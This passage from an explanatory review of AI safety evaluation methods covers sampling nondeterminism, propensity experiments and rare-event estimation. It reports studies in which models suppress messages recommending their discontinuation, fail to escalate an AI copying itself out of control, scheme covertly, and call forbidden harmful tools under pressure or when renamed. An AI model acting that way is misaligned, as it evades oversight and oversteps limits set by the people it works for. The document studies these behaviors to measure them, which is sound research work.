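Outputs can also differ between chips. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that a single chip usually repeats its own results, but two generations of chip may add numbers in different orders. Their arithmetic units also round differently, in ways the manufacturer has not documented. A provider may also *quantize* a model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. Because this changes the weights, the quantized model is strictly a new policy. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that the same open model has performed differently at different providers and lists quantization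 among the likely reasons.

Fixing the seed doesn't fully prevent responses from diverging. The same paper describes thousands of requests to OpenAI's service with fixed seeds, in which responses diverged rarely and mostly at a small number of token positions.

Rounding errors can change the compliance rate much more under greedy decoding than under sampling at $T = 1$. If a shift moves the probability of compliance from 49.99% to 50.01%, the rate at $T = 1$ hardly changes, but the greedy rate goes from 0 to 100%. A greedy model on a busy server therefore still has a within-context rate, with the randomness coming from other users' traffic. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly treats the problem as a shift in token probabilities that may matter at higher temperatures too.

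The judge can also be inconsistent. Larsen found that greedy responses were identical across all five seeds for 73.4% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B and 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge still gave these identical responses mixed labels for 1 of 643 requests with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature zero therefore came from the judge, which ran at $T = 1$.

### A case where safety held

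Providers often speed up a model with *speculative decoding*. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one at a time. If the draft model has poor safety training, its unsafe behavior might carry over to the final response.

*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this with open Llama and Qwen models. For the hardest case, Kadadekar trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers, which cut its own refusal rate on harmful requests from 93% to 2%. The target model produced exactly the same text with this draft model as with the ordinary one in all 4,006 samples. Theory predicts this because, at temperature zero, the target accepts a proposed token only if it would have chosen that token itself. A bad draft model can therefore slow generation but not change the answer.

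Speculative decoding produced the same response as the target model alone in 90.7% of 2,859 cases. Rounding caused the differences in the rest, and only 10 responses switched between safe and unsafe, as judged by an automatic text classifier. Changing the number format altered roughly half of the outputs, but no safety score moved by more than 2.7 percentage points.

The exact matches are strong evidence that the draft model had no influence under these conditions. The statistical comparisons are much weaker evidence, since each could reliably detect only a change of about 7 to 8 percentage points or more. They cannot rule out a change from one failure in 1,000 to one in 100. Kadadekar makes no claim about higher temperatures, where the danger is greater. The strict form of checking still preserves the target's probabilities at those temperatures, but a looser form gives up some of that accuracy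 for speed, which makes the draft model part of the policy.

### What an outside tester can control

Someone who runs an open model can set the temperature, keep the batches the same and choose the chip, but a customer of a commercial service has less control. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed usually can't remove the variation that comes from a provider's servers, and a customer may not know when the provider changes the model or its settings.

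Latif and colleagues did not set a temperature when they tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two Claude models, so their results reflect each service's defaults on the days they used it. On AILuminate, GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 115 of the 1,200 prompts, and OpenAI's filters blocked another 96. Latif and colleagues counted all 211 as safe, which gave an unsafe rate of 2.5%. Among the responses the judge evaluated, the rate was 3.0%.

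The first number describes what a customer would have received, and the second is closer to how the model behaves behind the filters. Neither shows what the same weights would do at another temperature.

### The weights or the deployed system

There is good evidence that the weights carry a tendency independent of the sampler. Howard and colleagues examined the internal activations of seven models at the end of the prompt, before the sampler had chosen any words. A simple classifier could predict from these activations whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding. Given one prompt that the model refused and one that it didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time for every model.

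Temperature also never changes the ranking of the tokens by probability. For a single token choice, the probabilities at $T = 1$ determine the probabilities at every other temperature. We can therefore think of the weights as defining a curve for each context, which gives the misbehavior rate at each temperature. A deployed system operates at one point on that curve.

It is a mistake to assign a single rate to a model's weights. The OLMo model's unsafe rate on AILuminate was 5.2% at one temperature and 14.1% at another, and there is no more reason to treat one figure as the rate of the weights than the other. Greedy decoding isn't a neutral standard either, because it hides every tendency that isn't the top choice.

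Some settings of a deployed system matter far more than temperature. Many reasoning models, for example, can answer with or without first writing out their reasoning. Chen and colleagues gave harmful requests to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in both modes. It failed to refuse 70.9% of them with reasoning on and 3.1% with reasoning off. This setting often works by changing the format of the prompt, which makes it part of the context rather than the sampler. However it works, a tester who sets it differently from the deployed system would be measuring a different system from the one people use.

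As with the masked disposition earlier, the best settings to test depend on who controls the sampler. A company that serves its own model should test it at the settings it deploys, including any filters. For downloadable weights, the tester needs the whole curve, or at least its highest point among settings that still give coherent text. For the OLMo model, that point was near $T = 1.3$, and a test that stopped at the usual maximum of 1.0 would have missed more than half of the risk.

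## Experiments that vary the prompt and the situation

Temperature applies to every context in the same way. Researchers can also keep the sampler fixed and change the context to learn which features of a situation make misbehavior more common.

*Propensity Inference*, by Olli Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, is a large experiment of this kind. The researchers pre-registered it, meaning they published their questions and planned analysis before collecting data. They took 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 test environments, all at a temperature of 1.

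Each environment gives the model a chance to engage in "unsanctioned behaviour", an act that violates norms or human intentions. In one, the model picks out important Slack messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI. In another, it reviews security alerts and can fail to escalate an incident in which an AI copied itself out of the company's control. GPT-5 judged each run against a written description of the act.

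The researchers varied 12 factors. Six are "strategic", in that they should matter to an agent pursuing goals of its own:

- whether the system prompt states a goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want
- whether the AI faces replacement or some other threat
- whether humans will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned act would work
- whether its written reasoning is private

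The other six factors are instructions to avoid misaligned acts, instructions to act independently or consult people, advice on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag that marks the model's reasoning. Each run drew a value for every factor independently at random, with a few exceptions where a factor did not fit an environment.

### Why odds ratios

The analysis uses logistic regression. If $p$ is the probability of the unsanctioned act and $F_1, \dots, F_{12}$ are the values of the factors, then

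$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

Here $b$ is a baseline for one model in one environment, and $c_i$ is the amount that a factor's value adds to the logarithm of the odds. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product, so each factor multiplies the odds by $e^{c_i}$. An *odds ratio* is the number by which a change multiplies the odds.

A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both increases of four percentage points, but the first makes misbehavior five times as common and the second makes it only 1.08 times as common. The odds ratios, 5.2 and 1.17, reflect this difference. An odds ratio of 2 means that the rate has roughly doubled only when misbehavior is rare. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, but it raises 33% to only 50% and 96% to only 98%.

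Järviniemi and colleagues studied changes in the rate because an absolute rate fits several explanations. A model that resists shutdown in a test may have a tendency toward self-preservation, or a carefully built prompt may be able to push it into almost anything. Removing the threat of shutdown and keeping everything else the same helps distinguish these explanations.

### What moved the rate

Goal instructions and goal conflict were the most influential strategic factors. Each multiplied the odds of misbehavior by roughly 1.5, according to UK AISI's own summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* Where either factor had a clear effect on a given model in a given environment, it raised the misbehavior rate in 92% of cases. Instructions to avoid misaligned acts, and instructions to consult people or act alone, also had large effects.

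Whether the act would work made little difference to how often the models misbehaved. An agent that misbehaves to bring about a result should care whether the act will work, so the researchers count this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences. They add that their hints about whether the act would work were often subtle, while the goal conflict took up several paragraphs.

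To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much the strategic ones improved the statistical model's fit, both on their own and when added to the non-strategic ones, and averaged the two improvements. Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the total improvement, and for most of the AI models the share was between 30% and 70%. The exact split means little because, as UK AISI acknowledges, a different choice of factors might have given a different one.

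The study found no clear trend in this share as models became more capable, though goal conflict seemed to affect the more capable models more. This difference is uncertain because it came largely from an environment in which a user tells the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification first, and the judge counted this as unsanctioned. When the researchers dropped this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models.

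Some effects differed by developer. Irrelevant material raised the misbehavior rate for Anthropic's models, lowered it for Meta's and barely changed it for Google's. Minor rewording had practically no effect, although rarer harms may be more sensitive to it.

The formula also misses much of the predictable variation. For a few pairs of model and environment, the researchers reran the same configurations 30 times to estimate how much of the variation came from the sampler alone. The regression captured only about half of the rest on average, even with extra details of each environment added. Much of a situation's effect therefore comes from details or combinations that a sum of separate effects leaves out.

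### Circular analysis

In the first versions of the environments, the models usually did nothing wrong. The researchers had to change the environments until misbehavior appeared, which sometimes took around a dozen attempts. This creates a problem they call *circular analysis*.

Suppose a model behaves well in a scenario that threatens to discontinue it. The designer revises the scenario until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees the misbehavior rate fall. This doesn't show that the model was protecting itself, because the designer had picked a version whose details happened to produce misbehavior, and almost any change to it would tend to lower the rate.

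Part of the problem is luck in sampling. Suppose the threat has no effect and the true rate is 2% in every version. A designer tries 20 versions, runs each 50 times, and keeps the one with the most failures. About 80% of the time, that version will have shown a rate of 6% or more. When the designer reruns it without the threat, the rate will probably be close to 2%, so the threat will seem to have tripled the rate.

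Sampling new responses from the chosen version would expose that mistake. It would not help if the version's rate really is higher because of an unusual combination of details that any edit might break. To test for that, the designer needs to compare the effect of removing the threat with the effects of other edits of about the same size.

Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by testing each revision on random combinations of factor values and on randomly chosen models. They looked for changes that raised the average rate, rather than the rate in the one combination they expected to be worst. Some bias could remain because the combinations were not equally common. For example, goal conflict was present in 75% of runs, so the revisions may suit runs with conflict better than runs without it. The researchers don't think this seriously affects their results.

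The researchers are less confident that the results carry over to ordinary use, because the environments were still built to produce misbehavior. Some models also noticed that they might be in a test. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed at least a suspicion of this in 30% of the transcripts checked.

Other experiments are more exposed to circular analysis. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) covers 400 scenarios that test for scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The researchers first ran four models with a long-term goal and a light hint to pursue it, and kept a scenario only if at least one model schemed. They later varied the goal and found it was the strongest driver of scheming. The direction of the effect agrees with the UK study and is probably right. But the selection favored scenarios that produced scheming when a goal was present, so the result probably overstates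 the size of the effect.

### Pressure and the names of tools

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) tests whether agents turn to a forbidden tool when a permitted one fails. Its 979 scenarios cover biosecurity, chemical security, cybersecurity and self-proliferation (an AI copying itself or gathering resources). Each scenario comes with six kinds of pressure, such as deadlines or a threat to the agent.

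The agent has a task and two tools that could complete it. The system prompt forbids one of them and describes the harm it would do. The safe tool always returns an error attributed to an internal fault. If the agent gives up or uses all 12 of its turns, it receives a message that increases the pressure, and there are 12 such messages. A scenario counts as a failure if the agent calls the harmful tool at any point.

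In a second version, the harmful tool has a harmless-sounding name. For example, "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" becomes "enable_direct_log_access_mode". The tool still does the same thing, and the system prompt still forbids it by name. The last column below gives the odds ratio for this change.

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, innocent name | Odds ratio for renaming |
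|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% | 6.4 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% | 1.4 |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% | |

The effect of pressure is hard to isolate because the full-pressure test also gives the agent 13 rounds in which to fail instead of one. If GPT-4o had a 4.7% chance of failing in each round, independently and with no effect of pressure, it would fail in 46.5% of scenarios, almost exactly the observed figure. The same calculation gives 25% for o3, well above the observed 10.5%. It gives only 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which failed in 78%, so pressure probably did affect that model.

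The rounds are not independent, since a model may be safe in some scenarios however many chances it gets to misbehave. The calculation therefore can't show that pressure had no effect on GPT-4o. A control group that received 12 neutral reminders would make the effect of pressure clearer. Sehwag and colleagues report that more than 90% of GPT-4o's harmful calls came immediately after a pressure message, though neutral reminders might also prompt a change of approach.

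Renaming the harmful tool is a cleaner comparison because both versions have the same number of rounds. It multiplied the odds of failure by about six to eight for o3, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. The models knew the rule, since they almost always said the tool was off limits when asked, but much of their restraint seems to have depended on its alarming name.

### A single tendency or a function

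One interpretation of this sensitivity is that a model's misbehavior rate is a function of the situation rather than a single number. The strongest evidence is that models' relative failure rates change with the situation. With no pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 fail about equally often, at 3.7% and 3.6%. Under full pressure, Gemini fails 77.8% of the time and Claude 12.2%, so a single score for each model could not predict both results.

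In the UK data, which of two models misbehaved more depended on the scenario. In one version of an office-email scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 89% of runs and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 1%. When the task was to escalate the report about an AI copying itself, Haiku failed in 0.3% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 18%. If a single general tendency to misbehave explained both results, the same model should have done worse in both.

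Another answer is that a stable underlying tendency produces the pattern, and situations bring it out to different degrees. *PropensityBench* also has evidence for this. With the alarming names, the same three models (o3, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4) had the three lowest failure rates in all four subject areas. The goal effects in the UK study also suggest a stable tendency because their direction was consistent, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as a sign of a general propensity.

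Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimated a model's level on a scale for each propensity and tested whether these levels help predict success on six ordinary benchmarks. They scored the predictions by the chance that a random success was ranked above a random failure. On a type of benchmark that the predictor had not seen, adding propensities raised this score by 0.019, a small but real gain. On familiar types, it made no reliable difference. They also found that system prompts could move most models up and down most of the scales almost as instructed, so a level describes the weights and the prompt together.

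Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful. Some philosophers concluded that character traits explain little. Their critics questioned the experiments or redefined traits to include sensitivity to situations.

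*Personas Are Not People* (2026) combines the two views in one formula:

$$Y = \tau + s(X) + \varepsilon$$

Behavior $Y$ is a stable level $\tau$, plus a response $s(X)$ to the situation $X$, plus noise. The UK regression has the same form on the log-odds scale, with $b$ as the level, the twelve effects as the response, and the sampler as the noise. However, it needs a separate $b$ for every pair of model and environment, so the level is stable only within one environment. This is a much weaker claim than that a model has one level of misalignment.

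The function is therefore the safer description, and summarizing it as a latent tendency is justified only if that tendency predicts behavior in new situations. Several narrow tendencies may predict behavior better than one broad one. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides tests for 28 tendencies, from risk aversion to need for power, and notes that the situation affects which of them help predict behavior. So far, Romero, Li and colleagues have checked the test questions but have not tested models with them. A second language model recovered the intended scoring range exactly for only 30.5% of the questions, though it was within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

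### Rates on prompts that an experimenter chose

Across all runs in the UK study, the models misbehaved 21% of the time. This is a mean rate over a distribution $D$ that the experimenters chose. They made goal conflict common, told the models to avoid unwanted or misaligned acts in only 15% of runs, and sampled some environments more than others to get more information for their budget.

GPT-5's overall misbehavior rate depended heavily on how many runs came from each environment. The model misbehaved in 30% of runs in one environment, where it had to flag an incorrect automated decision, and in none of its 5,309 runs in the other ten. Its overall rate was 9%, but it would have been 2.7% if each environment had counted equally. The researchers say confusion about the task explains some failures in the first environment, so it may account for part of GPT-5's 30%.

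Prompts that resemble ordinary use can give very different misbehavior rates. Elstner summarizes experiments in four realistic settings where agents had opportunities to scheme. The baseline rate of scheming was near zero except for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed 3% of the time in one setting. Prompt snippets written to encourage agency and pursuit of goals could produce high rates, but snippets from real agent products rarely did.

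Chosen prompts can still show that a behavior is possible and allow a fair comparison of two models on those prompts, even if one doubts that contrived scenarios are evidence of motives. They can also be used to measure an odds ratio. If goal conflict multiplies the odds by 1.5, it raises a rate of 20% in a tuned environment to about 27%, and a rate of one in a million in ordinary use to 1.5 in a million. The experiment doesn't measure the ordinary rate, and it measures the multiplier only in environments where misbehavior is common enough to count.

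## Experiments that estimate rare misbehavior with few samples

Brute-force sampling can find misbehavior too rare to appear in a few dozen samples when the model is small and the responses are short. Angell and colleagues gave the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, undisguised, to five open models. Each model answered every request once under greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. An automatic judge scored the responses.

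| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The extra samples also reversed the safety ranking of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Llama gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen when each request had few samples, but to more requests by 1,000 samples per request.

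The judge's false alarms could inflate the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses, a perfectly safe model would be flagged at least once on 63% of requests. But OLMo was flagged on only 17.9% of requests, so even if every flag was false, the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of its responses. If the judge is about equally reliable on both models, false alarms could account for only a small part of Llama 3.1 8B's 74%.

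### Importance sampling

This test took more than three million responses per model. *Importance sampling* can estimate the same within-context rates with fewer. The tester draws responses from a variant of the model that misbehaves often, called the *proposal*, and then corrects for the difference between the two:

1. Draw $k$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_k$ from the proposal $Q$ and have the judge label each one.
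2. For each harmful response, calculate its probability under the original policy $P$ and under $Q$. The ratio of the two is its weight.
3. Add up the weights of the harmful responses and divide by $k$.

With $J(y)$ equal to 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{Q(y_i \mid x)}\,J(y_i)$$

If the proposal produces a response 100 times as often as the original model does, each appearance of that response gets a weight of 1/100. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful response that the original model can.

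The scam model from earlier opens 0.2% of its responses with "Sure" and the rest with "Sorry". It helps after 90% of the "Sure" openings and 0.05% of the "Sorry" openings, which gives its true rate of 0.0023. Suppose the proposal opens with each word half the time and otherwise behaves like the original. In 1,000 draws from the proposal, we would expect about 450 responses that open with "Sure" and help. Each has a weight of 0.002/0.5, or 0.004, so together they contribute 450 × 0.004 / 1,000 = 0.0018 to the estimate.

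The remaining 0.0005 comes from responses that open with "Sorry" and help anyway. The proposal produces these only about once in 4,000 draws, so 78% of 1,000-draw runs contain none and give an estimate of around 0.0018. A single such response has a weight of nearly 2 and raises the estimate to about 0.0038. Although this proposal makes harmful responses nearly 200 times as common, its estimate is only as precise as one from 2.3 times as many ordinary samples.

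Under a better proposal, 10% of the responses that open with "Sorry" also go on to help. These helpful responses appear about 50 times in 1,000 draws, with a weight of about 0.01 each. The estimate is then typically within 4% of the true rate, which would take about 330,000 ordinary samples to match. A good proposal therefore has to make every likely form of the misbehavior more common, by roughly similar factors.

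### What the method found

Angell and colleagues built their proposal distributions by shifting a model's internal activations toward compliance, then blending the result with the original model to keep the importance weights moderate. Their estimates generally matched the rates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, on 20 leading questions each, and it saved the most samples where the behavior was rarest.

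That comparison covers only rates that 10,000 samples can measure. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 are compatible with any rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The researchers also left out requests for which brute-force sampling produced no harmful response. Their much smaller estimates, some below one in a billion, are therefore unchecked.

They also had another model, Grok 3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. The rewordings often changed the rate by orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful rewording raised the estimated rate from about one in eight million to 28% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from about one in a million to 19% for Phi-4. The high estimates are more trustworthy, because ordinary sampling of the worst rewordings quickly produced harmful responses.

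Minor rewording made almost no difference in the UK experiment, but that experiment measured average effects on fairly common acts. Grok 3's rewordings also preserve a request's meaning but not necessarily its tone. In any case, a precise estimate for one request is a poor guide to the rate for the same request in different words.

### Reaching one in a billion

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, targeted much rarer events. Their proposal distribution is a copy of the model trained to produce the event more often, and they restrain the training whenever the importance weights become too uneven. The training needs no examples of the event, an advantage over Angell and colleagues' method, which tunes its proposals on examples that may be hard to find.

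They tested more than 300 events with known probabilities, as low as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. In one group of tests, the event was that particular tokens appeared in the output. For events in that group with probabilities below one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. The estimates were rough: with 128 samples each on GPT-2, 95% of them fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average across events. That is close enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. It is uncertain whether the method would work as well for sabotage, which can take far more forms than the appearance of a token.

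*PosteriorBench* (2026) tests how well proposals cover the different forms a behavior can take. Xun, Johnson and colleagues drew one billion responses from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with 50 million for each of 20 ordinary prompts. They then used a text search to find every response with a certain feature, such as profanity or a mention of goblins. From these they built 21 tasks, with features that occurred at rates between one in 100,000 and one in ten. Because they had hundreds of genuine examples for each task, they could check whether a proposal produced the same variety of responses as the model.

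No method both needed few model calls and produced samples that resembled the model's genuine misbehavior. Methods that only changed the system prompt or shifted the activations stopped improving after about 100,000 calls. On one profanity task, the model with shifted activations produced mostly nonsense that happened to contain the right word. Training the model on its own genuine examples of the behavior took about a million calls to match the other methods. If a behavior occurs once in 100,000 responses, a million ordinary samples would contain about ten cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third without any of these methods.

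More faithful proposals also gave more accurate estimates of the rates. Every method did worse on behaviors that only a language model could judge, such as directly encouraging suicide, even though these behaviors occurred more than once in 5,000 responses. The large savings on simple events therefore may not carry over to complicated ones.

### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

*Splitting* methods work toward a rare event in stages, so they need a score that shows how close a sample came. If $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

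$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

A one-in-a-million event might consist of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance, and a tester can measure each stage with relatively few samples.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) used this approach to measure runaway responses, which are so long that they waste computing power. Its program, RARETRAP, needs only a model's responses, so it also works on commercial models. RARETRAP starts by generating 1,000 random prompts and recording the length of each response. It keeps the 100 prompts with the longest responses and sets a cutoff at the shortest of those responses. It then makes small random changes to the kept prompts, accepting a changed prompt only if its response is at least as long as the cutoff. Once it has a new set of 1,000 prompts, it repeats the process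 with a higher cutoff.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cutoffs rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118, and finally the target of 20,000. Each of the first three stages has a probability of 0.1 by construction. In the last set, 33.5% of prompts reached the target, so the estimate is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 = 0.000335$$

or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 calls to the model, in which ordinary sampling would have found only one runaway response on average. In four settings where the researchers also ran ordinary sampling, the average results agreed. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

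The randomness in RARETRAP comes mainly from the prompts. The ten open models used greedy decoding, so each prompt gave the same response every time. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sampled their responses at the provider's default settings, so their results reflect randomness in both the prompts and the responses. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude. That share fell to about 30% by the fourth stage because the search favored prompts that passed the filter.

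In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt fixed, so only the responses varied by chance. Their method generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to copy some and drop others. Suppose there are 100 partial responses, each with a weight of 0.01, and four of them look as if they may turn toxic. The program makes 50 copies from those four and keeps 50 of the other 96. To preserve each group's total weight, each copy now has a weight of 0.04/50, or 0.0008, and each of the others has 0.96/50, or 0.0192. If five of the copies end up toxic and none of the others do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0008, or 0.4%.

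The original model generates every token, and the estimate is correct on average however the program groups the partial responses, but a bad grouping makes it less precise. On a small story-writing model with a toxicity rate of about one in 80,000, the best groupings, which were based on the model's internal activations, gave estimates as precise as ordinary sampling would with about twice as many samples. Random grouping was less precise than ordinary sampling. Even with one of the best groupings and more than 14,000 samples per run, the estimates varied between runs by more than the toxicity rate.

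Liu and colleagues also report that their method was more accurate than Angell and colleagues' method on harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. But in two of the three request categories in their main comparison, the proposal they built for Angell and colleagues' method produced harmful responses less often than the original model did. This suggests that the proposal was badly tuned, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well importance sampling performs with a good proposal.

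Their stronger evidence comes from changing the definition of harm after sampling. They lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. From the old samples, the best versions of their method estimated about 28.5, while Angell and colleagues' method estimated 12.1. A proposal aimed at the original event rarely produces the responses that the new definition adds. This matters because developers revise their definitions of harmful content.

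In August 2026, members of the same group had combined splitting with learned proposals in a method called adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo. It builds on *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, which describes how to learn a "twist" function that predicts how promising a partial response is and directs computation to the most promising ones. According to Xun and colleagues, the newer method trains this function on responses with progressively higher classifier scores, so training can begin before any response shows the full behavior. It also fixes the prompt, so the randomness comes from sampling the responses.

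Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) also fixed the prompt in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. Their program repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, writes a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result using a rule that favors stories with unusual reading-difficulty scores. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it never found one.

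Splitting and related methods need a graded score. Response length is one, but Xun and colleagues point out that many dangerous acts have no natural gradation. For example, an agent either tries to hack a website or doesn't. They excluded the August method from their benchmark for this reason. A tester could have a judge score how close each run came to hacking, but if the worst runs show no warning signs, a search for higher scores will move away from them.

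### Estimates from a model's internals

Research on this problem in language models began with very small ones. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied transformers (the standard type of language model) with one, two and four layers. They asked how often a random prompt would make a particular token the model's top choice. The models always output their top choice, which is called greedy decoding, so only the prompts were random. The prompts came from eight simple distributions, such as random English words or fragments of computer code.

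They ran about 4.3 billion prompts per model and distribution to find the true probabilities. They then chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model calls. Importance sampling, which here searched for prompts that favored the target token, gave the best results. A method they call *activation extrapolation* did worse but still beat ordinary sampling.

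One form of activation extrapolation splits the model's final internal state into two parts and assumes that they vary independently. Suppose the target token appears only when both parts take unusual values, each of which occurs once in 10,000 prompts. In 65,536 prompts, each unusual value would appear about six or seven times, but the two would probably never appear together. Combining every observed first part with every observed second part gives about 4.3 billion artificial states, and both unusual values appear in about one in 100 million of them. This gives an estimate of the token's probability without any prompt that produces the token. The estimate is right if the two parts are independent, but may be badly wrong if they are linked.

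Wu and Hilton remained interested in estimates based on a model's internals, even though these performed worse than importance sampling, because importance sampling has to find examples of the behavior. If prompts that cause the behavior are hard to find, the importance sampling estimate will probably be zero. An estimate based on internals could still reveal a danger that nobody has managed to trigger. Developers could also train a model to reduce that estimate, whereas training it to lower an importance sampling estimate is essentially the familiar practice of training on bad prompts that a search has found.

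*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies splitting to a model's internal activations. The method works in stages, using gradients to find small changes to the activations that bring the model closer to the rare event. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the sampled activations match those that real prompts produce.

A serious objection to estimating rare probabilities from a model's internals is that it may be impossible to do this both quickly and accurately for every network. A neural network can encode a logic puzzle so that it outputs a forbidden token only when the prompt contains a solution. A method that could always estimate the probability of that token to within a factor of two would return zero only for puzzles with no solution, so it could be used to determine whether any given puzzle has one. Most computer scientists believe that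 no fast method can do this for every puzzle.

Despite this objection, estimation may still be possible for networks produced by ordinary training, which may be far more regular than a puzzle designed to be hard. A method could also be useful if it were right on average over many similar networks but wrong about some of them, though it would offer less reassurance against a trigger that someone had deliberately hidden. So far, the evidence that a model's internals can help comes from single tokens in tiny models, and it is too early to say whether the approach will extend to complex behavior in large ones.

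### Events that a proposal never reaches

Importance sampling can give an estimate that looks precise but is badly wrong. Suppose a model gives one type of harmful response once in a million samples and another, perhaps in a different language, once in 10,000. Suppose also that the proposal distribution makes the rarer type common but produces the other only once in a billion draws. An estimate from 1,000 draws will then almost certainly be about one in a million, with little apparent error, even though the true rate is about 100 times higher.

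The method is still correct on average, but only because about one run in a million would include the missing type. That one response would have a weight of 100,000 and raise the estimated probability to 100, even though a probability can't exceed 1. Nobody will run the test often enough for this to matter. Finding no harm in samples from a proposal therefore doesn't put an upper limit on the probability of harm the way finding none in samples from the original model does.

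One safeguard is to draw a tenth of the responses from the original model and calculate the weights for the combined proposal, so that no weight can exceed ten. But if the other draws miss a type of harm, this safeguard detects it only as well as an ordinary test one tenth the size. In 1,000 draws, about 100 would come from the original model, and they would probably include no example of a harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses.

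Longer responses make the problem worse, because a response's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If the original model gave each of 2,000 tokens just 1% more probability than the proposal did, the weight would be about 440 million. Angell and colleagues outline how to extend their method to conversations and reasoning models, but their experiments cover only single responses without reasoning. For an agent, the tester would also have to simulate the users, files and websites it encounters.

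Outside testers are also limited because importance sampling requires the probability of each response under the original model, and the best proposal distributions require access to that model's weights or activations. RARETRAP avoids these requirements but needs a graded score.

Researchers using any of these methods must still decide which prompts to count. A method that fixes the prompt gives a within-context rate, and combining such rates requires choosing the prompts and their weights. RARETRAP generates its own prompts, which are 40-token strings built from a second model's vocabulary and need not make sense. Changing the second model altered some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the rate of runaway responses was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.9% with prompts built from a small Qwen model's. Eshra and colleagues say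 that such figures are useful for comparing models on the same prompts but do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in actual use.

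## Forecasting rare misbehavior from small tests

A model may show no failures in a thousand test contexts and still fail in one of the next hundred thousand. A tester who has no examples of the failure to guide a search can instead measure how the misbehavior rate rises from the test's typical contexts to its worst ones, and assume the trend continues.

### Extending a line through the worst contexts

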